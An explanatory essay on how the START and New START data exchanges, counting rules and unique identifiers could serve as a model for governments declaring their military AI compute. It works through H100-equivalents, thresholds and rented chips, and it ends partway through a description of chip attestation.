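# START and New START data exchanges as a model for declaring military AI compute

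## What the two treaties exchanged, and what governments would have to declare about AI compute

In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), the first agreement that obliged them to cut their long-range nuclear forces. It took effect in 1994, after the Soviet Union had broken up and Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had taken on its obligations, and expired in December 2009. New START, a successor between the United States and Russia alone, ran from February 2011 to February 2026. Both treaties capped launchers, bombers and warheads, and required each side to send the other a detailed list of what it had and where, report changes to that list, and let the other side's inspectors check the entries. Some researchers see this practice as a precedent for agreements on artificial intelligence, because the most capable AI systems depend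 on large numbers of specialised chips that a government could, in principle, count and declare in a similar way.

### What the treaties limited

Both treaties covered strategic weapons, meaning those with the range to reach the other side's homeland: land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs), and heavy bombers. The dates and ceilings below come from the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* and the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022).

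| | START | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | 1991 | 8 April 2010 |
| In force | 1994 to 5 December 2009 | 5 February 2011 to 5 February 2026 |
| Warheads | 6,000 | 1,550 deployed |
| Launchers and bombers | 1,600 | 800, deployed or not |
| Deployed missiles and bombers | no separate figure | 700 |

The Arms Control Association puts the fall in the warhead ceiling from START to New START at 74 percent, but the two treaties counted warheads differently. START assigned a set number of warheads to each missile or bomber and then counted the missiles and bombers. New START counted the re-entry vehicles (the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere) on each deployed missile. It also counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry 16 to 20.

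New START did not cap missiles in storage, but each side had to keep them at listed sites away from the launchers, number them and report where they were. This may be the more useful precedent for AI chips, since a government could agree to declare its chips without agreeing to hold fewer of them.

The US Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26 in December 2010. The two governments extended it by five years, the most its text allowed, through diplomatic notes on 3 February 2021, two days before it would have lapsed. Russia stopped carrying it out in February 2023, and it expired three years later without a replacement. There had also been a fourteen-month gap between the end of START and the start of New START.

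### The parts of the exchange

When the presidents signed New START, the US State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation (2010) published a list of the parts of the treaty's verification system. START had used much the same parts, but its system was more burdensome and expensive.

- The database held the numbers, locations and technical characteristics of each side's weapons and facilities. The two sides exchanged a full, updated version every six months. In START it formed a separate memorandum of understanding (MOU).
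- A unique identifier is a number that belongs to one missile or bomber only. Under New START every ICBM, SLBM and heavy bomber had one, and inspectors could compare it with the declared number.
- Notifications were messages in a fixed format that reported changes between full exchanges. Russia, for example, had to tell the United States 48 hours before a new solid-fuel missile left the Votkinsk factory, and again when it arrived.
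- On-site inspections let each side visit the other's listed facilities at short notice. New START allowed 18 a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places that held only non-deployed ones.
- National technical means are a state's own satellites and other remote sensors. Both sides promised not to interfere with them and, with some exceptions, not to hide things from them.
- Telemetry is the stream of measurements that a missile transmits during a test flight. START obliged the two sides to share nearly all of it; New START cut this to an annual exchange on up to five launches.
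- A consultative commission of officials from both sides met to settle questions about carrying out the treaty. New START's, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, was to meet at least twice a year.

Most of this depends on the database. Notifications keep it current, identifiers tie its entries to particular objects, and inspectors check a sample of its entries. Satellites are the exception because they work whether or not the other side cooperates.

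### How the system grew

Washington and Moscow began with simpler arrangements. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced a first agreement in 1972, and each side checked the other's compliance with satellites and, presumably, spies. Satellites can count missile silos and submarines, but not the warheads under a nose cone or the spare missiles in a warehouse. The SALT II treaty of 1979, which never entered into force, added agreed totals for each category of weapon. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, added detailed data exchanges and on-site inspections. START extended the exchanges and inspections to the long-range weapons that mattered most to each side.

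*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that the pattern extends beyond these treaties. It compares verification across US-Soviet arms limits, nuclear test bans and the agreements that stop other states from acquiring nuclear weapons. Each of the strongest systems followed a weaker one. International inspectors began with research reactors and only later covered all of a state's nuclear facilities. The strongest system in each group has had no known major failure, but some of the weaker predecessors did fail. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) at first concentrated on facilities that states had declared, and they repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a bomb by using undeclared facilities, and governments strengthened the system in response.

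Baker therefore advises building a limited verification system for AI early, with legal powers and methods that governments can expand quickly once they want to. Officials would get used to inspections while the stakes were low and learn which fears about secrecy were justified. Baker also recommends early work on ways to inspect AI hardware without exposing the data and software on it.

The history supports the advice only up to a point, because it covers a handful of cases and shows the order of events but not their cause. Iraq's near success and the thaw between Washington and Moscow in the late 1980s may have done more to produce strong systems than the earlier weak ones did. The systems have not always grown, either. New START's was simpler and cheaper than START's by design, and there has been no successor since February 2026. Baker also had a somewhat different task in mind, which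 was checking rules on how companies and states train large AI models, partly through mechanisms on the chips. A list of a government's own chips would be more modest, though such rules would probably need one.

### AI chips, and why a rival would want a count

An AI chip is a processor designed for the calculations that train and run AI models, mostly multiplications of very large tables of numbers. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), and Nvidia is the best-known maker. Training a large model takes thousands of AI chips. Each server holds several chips, and fast network links connect many servers into a cluster that can work on a single job. A data center is the building that houses clusters and supplies their power and cooling.

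Chips differ a great deal in speed, so a bare count says little. Analysts therefore convert them into H100-equivalents, after an Nvidia chip from 2022:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak speed of one chip ÷ peak speed of one H100)

For a mixed stock, a government would convert the count of each chip model into H100-equivalents and add up the results. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second at half precision, a number format common in AI work. Its predecessor, the A100, manages about 312 trillion, so 10,000 A100s come to roughly 3,150 H100-equivalents. The conversion is rough because the result depends on the number format and leaves out memory, which often determines how fast a chip runs a finished model. Nvidia's H200 has more and faster memory than the H100 but counts as one H100-equivalent because its peak speed is the same.

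Government compute means the AI chips that a state's military, intelligence and other agencies own, rent or have contractors run for them. It roughly limits how large a model those agencies can train and how many copies of a model they can run at once for intelligence analysis, cyber operations or planning. A state that does not know a rival's figure may assume it is high and build to match it. US officials made a similar case for New START. According to the Congressional Research Service, General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, testified in 2019 that the treaty's monitoring gave visibility into Russian forces and that its limits made their future size predictable.

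There are good reasons to doubt the comparison. A long-range missile has one use, but the same chips can forecast the weather one day and search for software flaws the next. A government can also rent chips from a commercial cloud, perhaps in another country, so a list of what it owns may understate what it can use. Secrecy is another objection, since a list of sites would show adversaries where to attack. Baker replies that the United States and the Soviet Union disclosed the locations of their nuclear weapon bases, and that nearly all states have disclosed those of their nuclear energy facilities. This is a reasonable answer about locations, but it does less to address what inspectors might learn once inside, which is why Baker wants the privacy-preserving methods first. Baker also concedes that states currently give AI security a low priority and would probably accept only less burdensome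 verification than they did for nuclear weapons.

### Public figures on government compute

Neither the United States nor China appears to publish a count of the AI chips its armed forces and intelligence services use. The public figures are partial, vary in quality, and mostly date from 2025.

The best-documented American owner is the Department of Energy, whose laboratories design and maintain the country's nuclear weapons. El Capitan, the supercomputer at its Lawrence Livermore laboratory, has about 44,000 AMD MI300A processors by official count. The MI300A is almost exactly as fast as an H100 at half precision, so El Capitan has about 44,000 H100-equivalents. In October 2025 the department announced plans for Solstice, a much larger machine at its Argonne laboratory with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Each Blackwell chip is worth an estimated two and a half H100s, which would give Solstice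 about 250,000 H100-equivalents.

The published figures for US military and intelligence agencies are in dollars and gigawatts. In July 2025 the Pentagon's digital and AI office awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In November 2025 Amazon said it would invest up to $50 billion to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity for US government customers, including those with classified work. This capacity is only planned, and converting it to H100-equivalents would require knowing which chips Amazon will install.

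China's industry ministry put the country's "intelligent computing" capacity in mid-2025 at 788 exaflops, or 788 quintillion operations a second. That is about 800,000 H100-equivalents if the ministry counts at half precision. The total covers both commercial and public data centers and does not list the government's or the People's Liberation Army's share separately. Outside researchers who study the army's purchases rely on procurement notices, which identify particular systems but do not give a total.

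*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) gives a worldwide estimate from public data on some 500 large clusters. It attributes about three quarters of the computing power in those data to the United States and 15 percent to China, and finds that companies' share rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. This suggests that governments own a small part of the total, but the data cover perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's capacity, and classified machines are the most likely to be missing.

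### Where matters stand in late 2026

No published agreement requires one state to declare its AI chips to another. The closest equivalent was a domestic rule in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies and other organisations to report large computing clusters to the US government, with their location and total computing power. The threshold was 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at half precision. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

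China's commerce ministry said on 24 September 2026 that China and the United States had held a first dialogue on AI as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Both governments then announced a standing dialogue at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred term for AI, and promised the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has "AI Dialogue" and "in November 2026". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduced the White House text beside the Chinese one. The two sides also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, and according to Xinhua their militaries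 agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication.

In a speech on 10 November covered by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the aims as comparing methods of testing advanced models before release, keeping human judgment in command, and warning each other of serious incidents. None of these involves hardware. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. New START had written rules on both points.

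Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The report mentions no separate session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the leaders' meeting was the promised November exchange. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* says the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) adds that neither side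 had explained how it would work in practice.

The politics around chips were getting worse. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese entities can rent in overseas data centers. Two Chinese ministries objected. Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA.

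Nuclear talks offer a hint of how Beijing might respond to a proposal for declarations. Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin of Russia discussed nuclear arms in Shenzhen, the first such talks between leaders since New START expired, but announced no concrete agreement. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that China has long held that the United States and Russia, with more than 5,000 warheads each against its estimated 600 or more, should make substantial cuts before asking it to accept limits. A government that believes it is behind in AI chips could well take the same position, even on a declaration that sets no limits, because the declaration would show its rival how far behind it is.

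## Deciding what to count and building the database

A government that agreed to declare its AI chips would need to know what belongs on the list, how much detail to give about each site, and how to turn the entries into a total. The START negotiators settled these questions for missiles in a Memorandum of Understanding (MOU), which had the same legal force as the rest of the treaty. New START put a revised version in Part Two of its protocol. Much of the design would work for chips, but chips come in very small groups and governments can rent them, which would create two problems that missiles did not.

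### The START database

The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding* describes four sections and ten annexes. The right-hand column below is an extrapolation to chips. Throw-weight is roughly the weight a missile can carry towards its targets.

| Part of the MOU | Contents | Possible counterpart for chips |
|---|---|---|
| Section I | Warheads and throw-weight attributed to each missile type; warheads attributed to bombers | H100-equivalents for each chip model |
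| Sections II to IV | National totals, including missiles with a reduced warhead number and items such as test launchers | National totals |
| Annexes A to C | Missiles, launchers and bombers, base by base | Chips, site by site |
| Annex D | Missiles at space launch sites | Chips at government science centers |
| Annex E | Eliminated facilities (none at signature) | Closed data centers |
| Annexes F to H | Technical data for each type of missile, bomber and cruise missile | Speed, memory and power of each chip model |
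| Annex I | Other lists, such as each side's names for the weapons and the airports where inspectors arrive | Names of chip models, operators and suppliers |
| Annex J | Rules for coordinates, diagrams, photographs and measurements | The same |

The annexes held the entries and the sections held the sums. To get a warhead total, each side counted its deployed missiles of each type, base by base, and multiplied:

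warheads for a type = number of deployed missiles × warheads attributed to one missile of that type

The US State Department's *START Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* lists 336 US Trident II missiles as of 1 January 2009, counted at eight warheads each, for a total of 2,688. The formula for H100-equivalents works the same way, with chip models in place of missile types. Because the START totals had to match the entries, each side could check the other's arithmetic, and neither could change a total without changing the figure for at least one base.

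The US State Department's *Definitions Annex* lists 19 kinds of facility, including factories, repair and storage facilities, test ranges and static displays. A compute declaration that listed only data centers would miss the warehouses that hold boxed chips and the plants where contractors build them into servers.

The US State Department's *START Treaty Annex J to the MOU* calls for each site's latitude and longitude to the nearest minute, which locates it to within about a mile. Soviet negotiators had worried that more exact coordinates would have military value. The two sides gave seconds only where two places of the same type or appearance lay within a minute of each other. Commercial data centers often stand side by side, so governments declaring chips would need this exception much more often.

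Each site open to inspection also needed a scale diagram showing its boundary, its road and rail entrances, and every structure large enough for the declared items. The diagrams could leave out buildings with doors too small for a missile. Door size would not work as a test for chips, since a server fits through any door. Electrical capacity would be a better test, because a room cannot run a large cluster without enough power and cooling. But two servers with 16 H100s between them need only about 20 kilowatts, so this test would miss the smallest clusters.

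The MOU also had a convention for entries without data. "NONE" meant that a side had no such item, a dash that the category did not apply to it, and a blank that the data did not exist yet but would follow. A compute form would need a similar convention, because an empty cell beside "classified clusters" could mean any of these, or a refusal to answer.

### Exchanging data before signing

The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged their first full set of data before they signed START in July 1991. In late 1990 they chose 1 September 1990 as the common date for the figures, which left time to study each other's data before the signing. The United States listed 2,246 deployed missiles and bombers, and the Soviet Union listed 2,500.

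Listing a figure did not mean that the other side agreed with it, except in Section I, where the two sides had agreed on the initial warhead and throw-weight values for existing missile types. Each side could therefore challenge any other entry later without being told that it had already accepted the figure.

The Soviet Union also reported 37 fixed test launchers, but the treaty allowed only 25. Since this limit would apply from the first day, the Soviet Union had to destroy 12 launchers before the treaty took effect. It had disclosed the surplus before the limit was binding, so it could correct the problem without a dispute over a violation. Governments that set a ceiling on chips without seeing each other's figures would risk finding such a surplus after the ceiling had come into force.

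A fixed date also means the figures can be outdated by the time a treaty is signed. The Soviet figures included 12 launchers on one old submarine that the Soviet Union eliminated before the signing. The eleven months between the data date and the signing made little difference to most missile forces, but a government buying AI chips quickly could have a very different stock after that long. A compute baseline would need a date closer to signature, or a second exchange just before it.

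An early exchange also reveals information even if the talks then fail. Each side had less to reveal in 1990, because satellites had already shown it most of the other's silos, submarines and bombers. Outsiders know much less about government chips, especially when a few thousand of them are in a larger commercial building. One solution is to exchange the data in stages, as START's negotiators did. They exchanged numbers before signing, photographs on the day of signing, and site diagrams within 30 days afterwards. Two governments could start with totals and their largest sites, and hold back the rest until they had signed.

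New START scheduled its data exchange later than START did. The two sides exchanged site diagrams within 45 days of signature and the data within 45 days of the treaty's entry into force. They could wait because they already had fifteen years of START data. Washington and Beijing have no similar history of exchanging data on chips, so START is the better model for them.

### Public and confidential data

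START let each side publish all of both sides' data for 1 September 1990, along with the photographs. According to the US State Department's *START Treaty*, coordinates and site diagrams had to stay confidential unless both sides agreed otherwise, and the two sides had to consult about releasing other data.

The two governments released totals twice a year, and the State Department would send the full unclassified MOU to anyone who asked, so outside analysts could get figures for each base and weapon. In *New START Data Exchange*, written for the Federation of American Scientists after the first exchange under the new treaty, Kristensen says he was told that Washington did not publish the document because Russia objected.

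New START restricted publication more than START did. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, each side could publish what it liked about its own forces, but needed agreement in the consultative commission to publish what it had learned about the other's. Coordinates, site diagrams and unique identifiers also stayed confidential unless the commission agreed to release them. These restrictions did not apply to the three totals that the treaty capped. A US official told Kristensen that all the exchanges were classified and that even general numbers might not be released. Kristensen objected that the treaty was supposed to lead to talks with other nuclear states, which would now learn less.

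Governments would probably more readily accept a compute exchange that made only totals public. Withholding the details would also protect cloud companies, which treat the size of their contracts as a trade secret. But legislators, researchers and other governments could not check the totals. If the exchange published entries for each site, they could compare a declared cluster with satellite pictures or procurement notices. As a compromise, the two sides could publish the number of chips of each model and withhold the sites. Outsiders could then at least check the conversion to H100-equivalents and compare the chip counts with the makers' sales.

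### What one missile or one chip counts for

START assigned each missile type a set number of warheads and counted that number for every deployed missile of the type, even one that carried fewer. New START counted the re-entry vehicles actually on board, including conventional ones, and its "warhead" was a unit for calculating the total rather than a physical object.

Bombers needed a special rule because neither country keeps nuclear weapons on board from day to day, so a literal count would have been zero. START attributed ten warheads to each of the first 150 American bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles and eight to each of the first 180 Soviet ones, though it let each bomber carry many more warheads. New START attributed only one warhead to each bomber, on the reasoning that bombers are too slow for a surprise first strike.

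The choice of counting rule greatly changed the totals. In January 2009 the United States declared 216 bombers with 1,062 attributed warheads, 940 of them attributed to 94 B-52s with cruise missiles. Under New START's rule the same bombers would count as 216 warheads, and the count for Russia's 77 bombers would fall from 616 to 77.

The 2009 data also show why the unit matters. START limited missiles and bombers, warheads, and throw-weight. The United States was ahead in missiles and bombers, by 1,198 to 814, and in warheads, by 5,576 to 3,909, but Russia was ahead in throw-weight, by 2,302 tonnes to 1,717.

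A compute declaration also has three plausible units, which are chips, electrical power and H100-equivalents. Chips are the easiest for an inspector to count, but a count ignores their speed. Electrical power is partly visible from outside, through substations and cooling equipment, so a rival could estimate it without help. But power is a poor guide to computing capacity because newer chips do more operations per watt. An H100 rated at 700 watts does about 1.8 times as many half-precision operations per watt as an A100 rated at 400. H100-equivalents come closest to what a rival wants to know, but both sides would have to agree on a value for each chip model, as the START parties did for missile types in Section I of the MOU.

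Declaring all three would be sensible. If a site listed 5,000 A100s, which need about 2 megawatts, but had enough power for 15,000, the other side would have a reason to ask questions.

Negotiators would also have to choose a number format for the H100-equivalent, or find a measure that hardly depends on the format. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses one such measure, called "total processing performance". This is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores 15,824 with 16-bit numbers (half precision). With eight-bit numbers it does about twice as many operations a second, so its score hardly changes, and a government could not make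 its chips look slower or faster by choosing a different format. An A100 scores 4,992, so it still counts as 0.315 of an H100.

New chip models would need a value as well. START gave a new missile type the largest number of re-entry vehicles with which its owner had flight-tested it. For many new types it also set a minimum, which depended on what the missile could lift:

minimum warheads = 40 percent of throw-weight ÷ weight of the lightest re-entry vehicle tested on that type, rounded down

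For a hypothetical missile with a throw-weight of 1,200 kilograms and a re-entry vehicle of 200 kilograms, the result is 2.4, so it would count as carrying at least two warheads even if its owner had tested it with one. The rule made it harder to pass off a large missile as a single-warhead weapon and add warheads later.

A similar minimum would be useful for chips, since a maker can limit a chip's speed in software and remove the limit later. Negotiators could rate each new chip type at the highest speed its maker has published or shown in a test, with a minimum based on features that are harder to disguise, such as memory and power rating. Governments with secret chips would have to reveal their speeds. START similarly required each side to exhibit new missile types so the other could measure them.

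Some future processors might not meet the definition of an AI chip. Under New START, either side could raise a new kind of weapon in the consultative commission, but the owner could deploy it while they argued. With chips, a new generation might be in wide use before the commission reached a decision, which could shorten a declaration's useful life by years. Scher and colleagues try to avoid the argument by counting any hardware above a certain total speed that could train or run AI models. This would also count supercomputers that do other work.

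Finally, the treaties had to define when an item began to count. A missile counted once it left the factory. START counted a new silo as holding a missile once builders had poured the concrete or 12 months after digging began, whichever came first. Counting a half-built data center as full would give a rival early warning. But it would also credit a government with chips it might never get, a serious drawback for China while the United States restricts its access to advanced chips.

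### How small a cluster to declare

A compute declaration needs a minimum size, because a few AI chips matter too little to list and can be almost anywhere. START needed no such threshold, since even a single intercontinental missile mattered enough to list.

Scher and colleagues propose a very low threshold for declaring compute. Their agreement, led by the United States and China, would limit the size of AI training runs to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at every cognitive task. Enforcing the limits would require covering nearly all AI chips, including private ones. Within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, each government would have to submit a register of every cluster in its jurisdiction with more than 16 H100-equivalents, then update it at least every 90 days. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips,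 the connections between them, and serial numbers or other identifiers where available.

The draft treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits a second, or are networked to work on a task together. A cluster also crosses the threshold if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the total for 16 H100s. Ten of Nvidia's H200s would be enough, at 141 gigabytes each, although they count as only ten H100-equivalents.

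The figure of 16 follows from the training limits. The time a training run takes is

time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × speed of one chip × share of that speed achieved)

An H100 can do about 1,980 trillion eight-bit operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them need about a week to do 10^22 operations, the level above which the draft requires approval for training. They need about two years to do 10^24, the level above which the draft bans training. A group with an undeclared cluster of this size could therefore easily reach the approval threshold but would find it impractical to reach the ban threshold.

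This reasoning does not apply to a declaration of government compute that comes without limits on training. A rival worried about intelligence analysis or cyber operations wants to know about thousands or tens of thousands of chips. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers and cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a register with that threshold would list many university departments and small government offices.

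A threshold of 16 chips would be very hard to check. Scher and colleagues think that data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and think that clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find. They concede that 16 is likely to be challenging, but consider lowering the threshold to eight. If neither side can find small clusters, a government may hide many of them without ever being caught, and one that forgets to declare a server room may appear to have cheated if the room is discovered. The armed forces would also object, because some small clusters will be on ships or at field headquarters, and a list of their locations would reveal where units are.

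The argument for a low threshold is that a high one would encourage governments to keep chips off the register by splitting them into smaller clusters. With a threshold of 1,000 H100-equivalents, a hundred clusters just below it would hold nearly 100,000, more than twice the capacity of El Capitan. With a threshold of 16, they would hold less than 1,600. The draft forbids breaking up clusters to avoid the register, but inspectors would still have to detect the split.

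Scher and colleagues also discuss phasing in the declarations, with data centers above 100,000 H100-equivalents declared in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. They point out that this would give governments more time to hide chips. For government compute alone, a reasonable compromise would be to list each site above 1,000 H100-equivalents in full and give one national total for everything smaller. The other side could not check that total closely, but the MOU set a precedent by covering some facilities that inspectors had no right to visit.

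The register would also differ from START in its timing. It would be due only after the agreement took effect, so the parties would sign without seeing each other's lists. However, the paper proposes reaching the full agreement in stages, starting with transparency measures, and an early data exchange would fit in that first stage.

### Contractor-run and rented chips

Intercontinental missiles, unlike computing power, are not rented out. Each side's armed forces operated their own weapons, and START forbade both sides to base them abroad, so the negotiators rarely had to work out which side a weapon belonged to.

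The few awkward cases were about which locations to list. American missile submarines operated from Holy Loch in Scotland. The United States argued that this was not "basing", listed the submarines under a missile facility in Charleston, South Carolina, and promised to leave Holy Loch within five months of START's entry into force. Under New START, the database did not include a test range that Russia leased at Leninsk in Kazakhstan, but Russia had to report when it moved missiles there or back.

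Chips need a rule about people and contracts as well. Three candidates give quite different results.

- **Ownership** counts the chips that the state has bought. Purchase records make it fairly easy to apply, but a government can shrink its total by renting.
- **Jurisdiction**, the rule in the MIRI draft, counts every cluster on a state's territory, whoever owns it. Renting at home does not help a government to avoid it. But the total does not show which chips the military uses, and chips rented in a country outside the agreement appear on nobody's register.
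- **Use** counts the chips that government agencies can call on, including those that contractors run for them. It comes closest to what a rival wants to know. It depends on contracts that only the government and its suppliers can see.

A contractor-run site is simple enough under a use rule. The US Department of Energy owns El Capitan and a private company runs the Livermore laboratory for it, but the machine serves the department either way. It is harder to place an agency that buys a model's answers from an AI company. The company may serve thousands of customers from the same chips, and none of them belongs to the agency even for an hour. One option is to convert use into an average:

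average H100-equivalents = H100-hours used in the period ÷ hours in the period

Six months is about 4,380 hours, so an agency that used 4.38 million H100-hours in that time would declare 1,000 H100-equivalents. That figure would be a poor guide to how much compute the agency could use in a crisis.

Bombers were hard to count because they were empty on a normal day but could be loaded from stores near the runway, so negotiators settled on an artificial number between zero and a full load. Similarly, a compute agreement could count reserved chips in full and on-demand use at its average, perhaps with an agreed multiplier to allow for surges. Any multiplier would be arbitrary, as START's ten warheads per bomber were, but both sides would apply the same one. Under the 2002 Moscow Treaty, by contrast, each side used its own method to decide which warheads were deployed.

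New START's bomber lists also offer a model for counting rented chips. Each base had one entry for the bombers assigned to it, called "based", and another for those present, called "located". A visiting bomber was listed as "based" at its home base and "located" at the base it was visiting, but only the "based" entry counted towards the totals. Chips that one country rents in another could likewise be listed as "based" with the user and "located" with the host, with only the user's entry counting. This would prevent the two governments from both counting the same chips.

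### A worked declaration

Suppose Country A declares its government compute. Its defence ministry owns and runs a data center with 6,000 A100s. Its intelligence agency owns another with 4,000 H100s. A contractor owns and runs 2,000 A100s and 3,000 H100s at a weapons laboratory, all for government work. The ministry has also reserved 5,000 H100s for a year in a commercial data center in Country B. An A100 counts as 0.315 H100-equivalents, so the laboratory has 2,000 × 0.315 + 3,000 = 3,630 H100-equivalents.

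| Entry | A100s | H100s | H100-equivalents by use | H100-equivalents by ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence ministry | 6,000 | 0 | 1,890 | 1,890 |
| Intelligence agency | 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Weapons laboratory | 2,000 | 3,000 | 3,630 | 0 |
| Rented block | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| **Total** | **8,000** | **12,000** | **14,520** | **5,890** |

The defence ministry has the most chips but the least computing capacity. Its chips have a total rated power of 2.4 megawatts, close to the intelligence agency's 2.8, but the agency has more than twice as many H100-equivalents.

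Counting chips by ownership instead of use cuts Country A's total by about three fifths, even though Country A has moved no chips and declared nothing false. Under a jurisdiction rule, its three domestic sites would total 9,520 H100-equivalents before adding any private clusters, and the rented block would appear on Country B's register. If Country B counted its own chips by use and treated Country A's ownership count of 5,890 as comparable, it would badly underestimate what Country A's agencies could do.

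The two governments could avoid much of this trouble by recording who owns, runs and uses the chips in each entry, and which country they are in. Either side could then work out the total under any of the counting rules. If they later changed the rule, they would only have to recalculate the total.

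## Marking individual missiles and individual chips

If a government declares 4,000 chips at a site, a rival's inspectors know how many to expect there, but they do not know whether the chips are the same ones they saw last year or whether the owner brought them from another site the night before. START's negotiators had the same problem with mobile missiles, so they had each one numbered.

### START's numbers for mobile missiles

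The US State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers*, an annex to START's inspection protocol, defines a unique identifier as a non-repeating alphanumeric production number, or a copy of it. The missile's owner applied the identifier using its own technology. Only intercontinental missiles built for mobile launchers had to have one.

Many of these missiles were kept in a launch canister, the tube that protects a missile and from which it is fired. For missiles that existed when the two sides signed, the owner had to number only the canister. For missiles that left the factory later, the owner had to number both the canister and the first stage (the missile's lowest section) and report the numbers as a pair, so that each canister matched exactly one first stage. The owner could not change the numbers afterwards. A missile kept without a canister had its number on the first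 stage.

Inspectors could usually read only the number on the canister, since they had no right to have it opened just to see the number on the missile. But when the owner took a missile out to destroy it, inspectors could also read the number on its first stage. If the two numbers did not match, the owner had put a different missile in the canister at some point.

The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* explains why the rule covered only mobile missiles. In the mid-1980s the Soviet Union began to deploy one type on roads and another on railways. Some American analysts doubted that the United States could count them, and feared that the Soviet Union would hide spare missiles and reload its launchers during a war. Washington also did not know how many mobile missiles Soviet factories had already built. The United States never deployed any, so in practice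 the numbering applied almost entirely to Soviet missiles.

START therefore combined the numbers with other checks. Foreign monitors lived beside the factory, and the owner had to give them each new missile's number before the missile left. Inspectors could read the numbers at bases, after field exercises and when the owner destroyed a missile. The escort chose where the inspectors stood, but they had to be able to read the number accurately from there.

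### How New START extended the numbers

New START extended identifiers to every ICBM, SLBM and heavy bomber. Each side again chose its own marking method and character size. The United States planned to use the tail numbers already on its bombers, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*.

The numbers on missiles in silos and submarines were harder to read, because an inspector could not see the first stage unless the missile was pulled out. The owner therefore had to repeat the number on or near the launcher and on any canister or loading tube. This spared both sides the danger and expense of removing missiles, but a copy beside a silo is weaker evidence than the number on the missile, since the owner put up both.

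The United States ended its permanent monitoring at the Russian missile factory in Votkinsk in December 2009, as START was expiring. New START did not restore it, so American officials could no longer count new missiles themselves. Critics pointed out that Russia supplied the list of identification numbers, and that Washington could not confirm that each number was unique. US negotiators replied that inspectors would still check the numbers at bases, and that Russia was adding only six or seven missiles a year, compared with dozens a year in the 1980s. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010) concluded that the identification numbers, advance notice of factory departures and inspections would together expose any militarily significant breach.

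The American reply depended on slow missile production and fifteen years of earlier counting. A compute agreement would have neither. One large data center can receive more chips in a month than the number of missiles Russia built while the treaty was in force.

### What a number proves

If an inspector reads a missile's number and finds it on the list for that base, the missile is very probably the one the owner declared. If the number is missing from the list or belongs to another base, the owner must explain the discrepancy. This makes it risky to mix hidden missiles with declared ones, or to bring hidden missiles to a declared base for maintenance.

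Inspectors learn nothing from the identifying number on a missile that never comes to a declared base. The Congressional Research Service accepts that START's rules would not have stopped a determined Soviet effort to build and hide extra missiles. Also, if an owner put the same number on two missiles, inspectors would notice only if they came across both.

The same limits would apply to chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in China. Nvidia's data-center chips leave the factory with serial numbers, but these help only if someone reads them and compares them with a list. Finding undeclared chips requires other evidence, such as production records.

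### The identities chips already have

Software can read a data-center chip's serial number, but an owner could alter the software or print a false label. Recent chips also have a cryptographic identity, which is much harder to copy. It works through a procedure called attestation:

1. The maker puts a private key (a long secret number) in the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
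2. Whoever is checking sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the random number with its private key and sends back the result.
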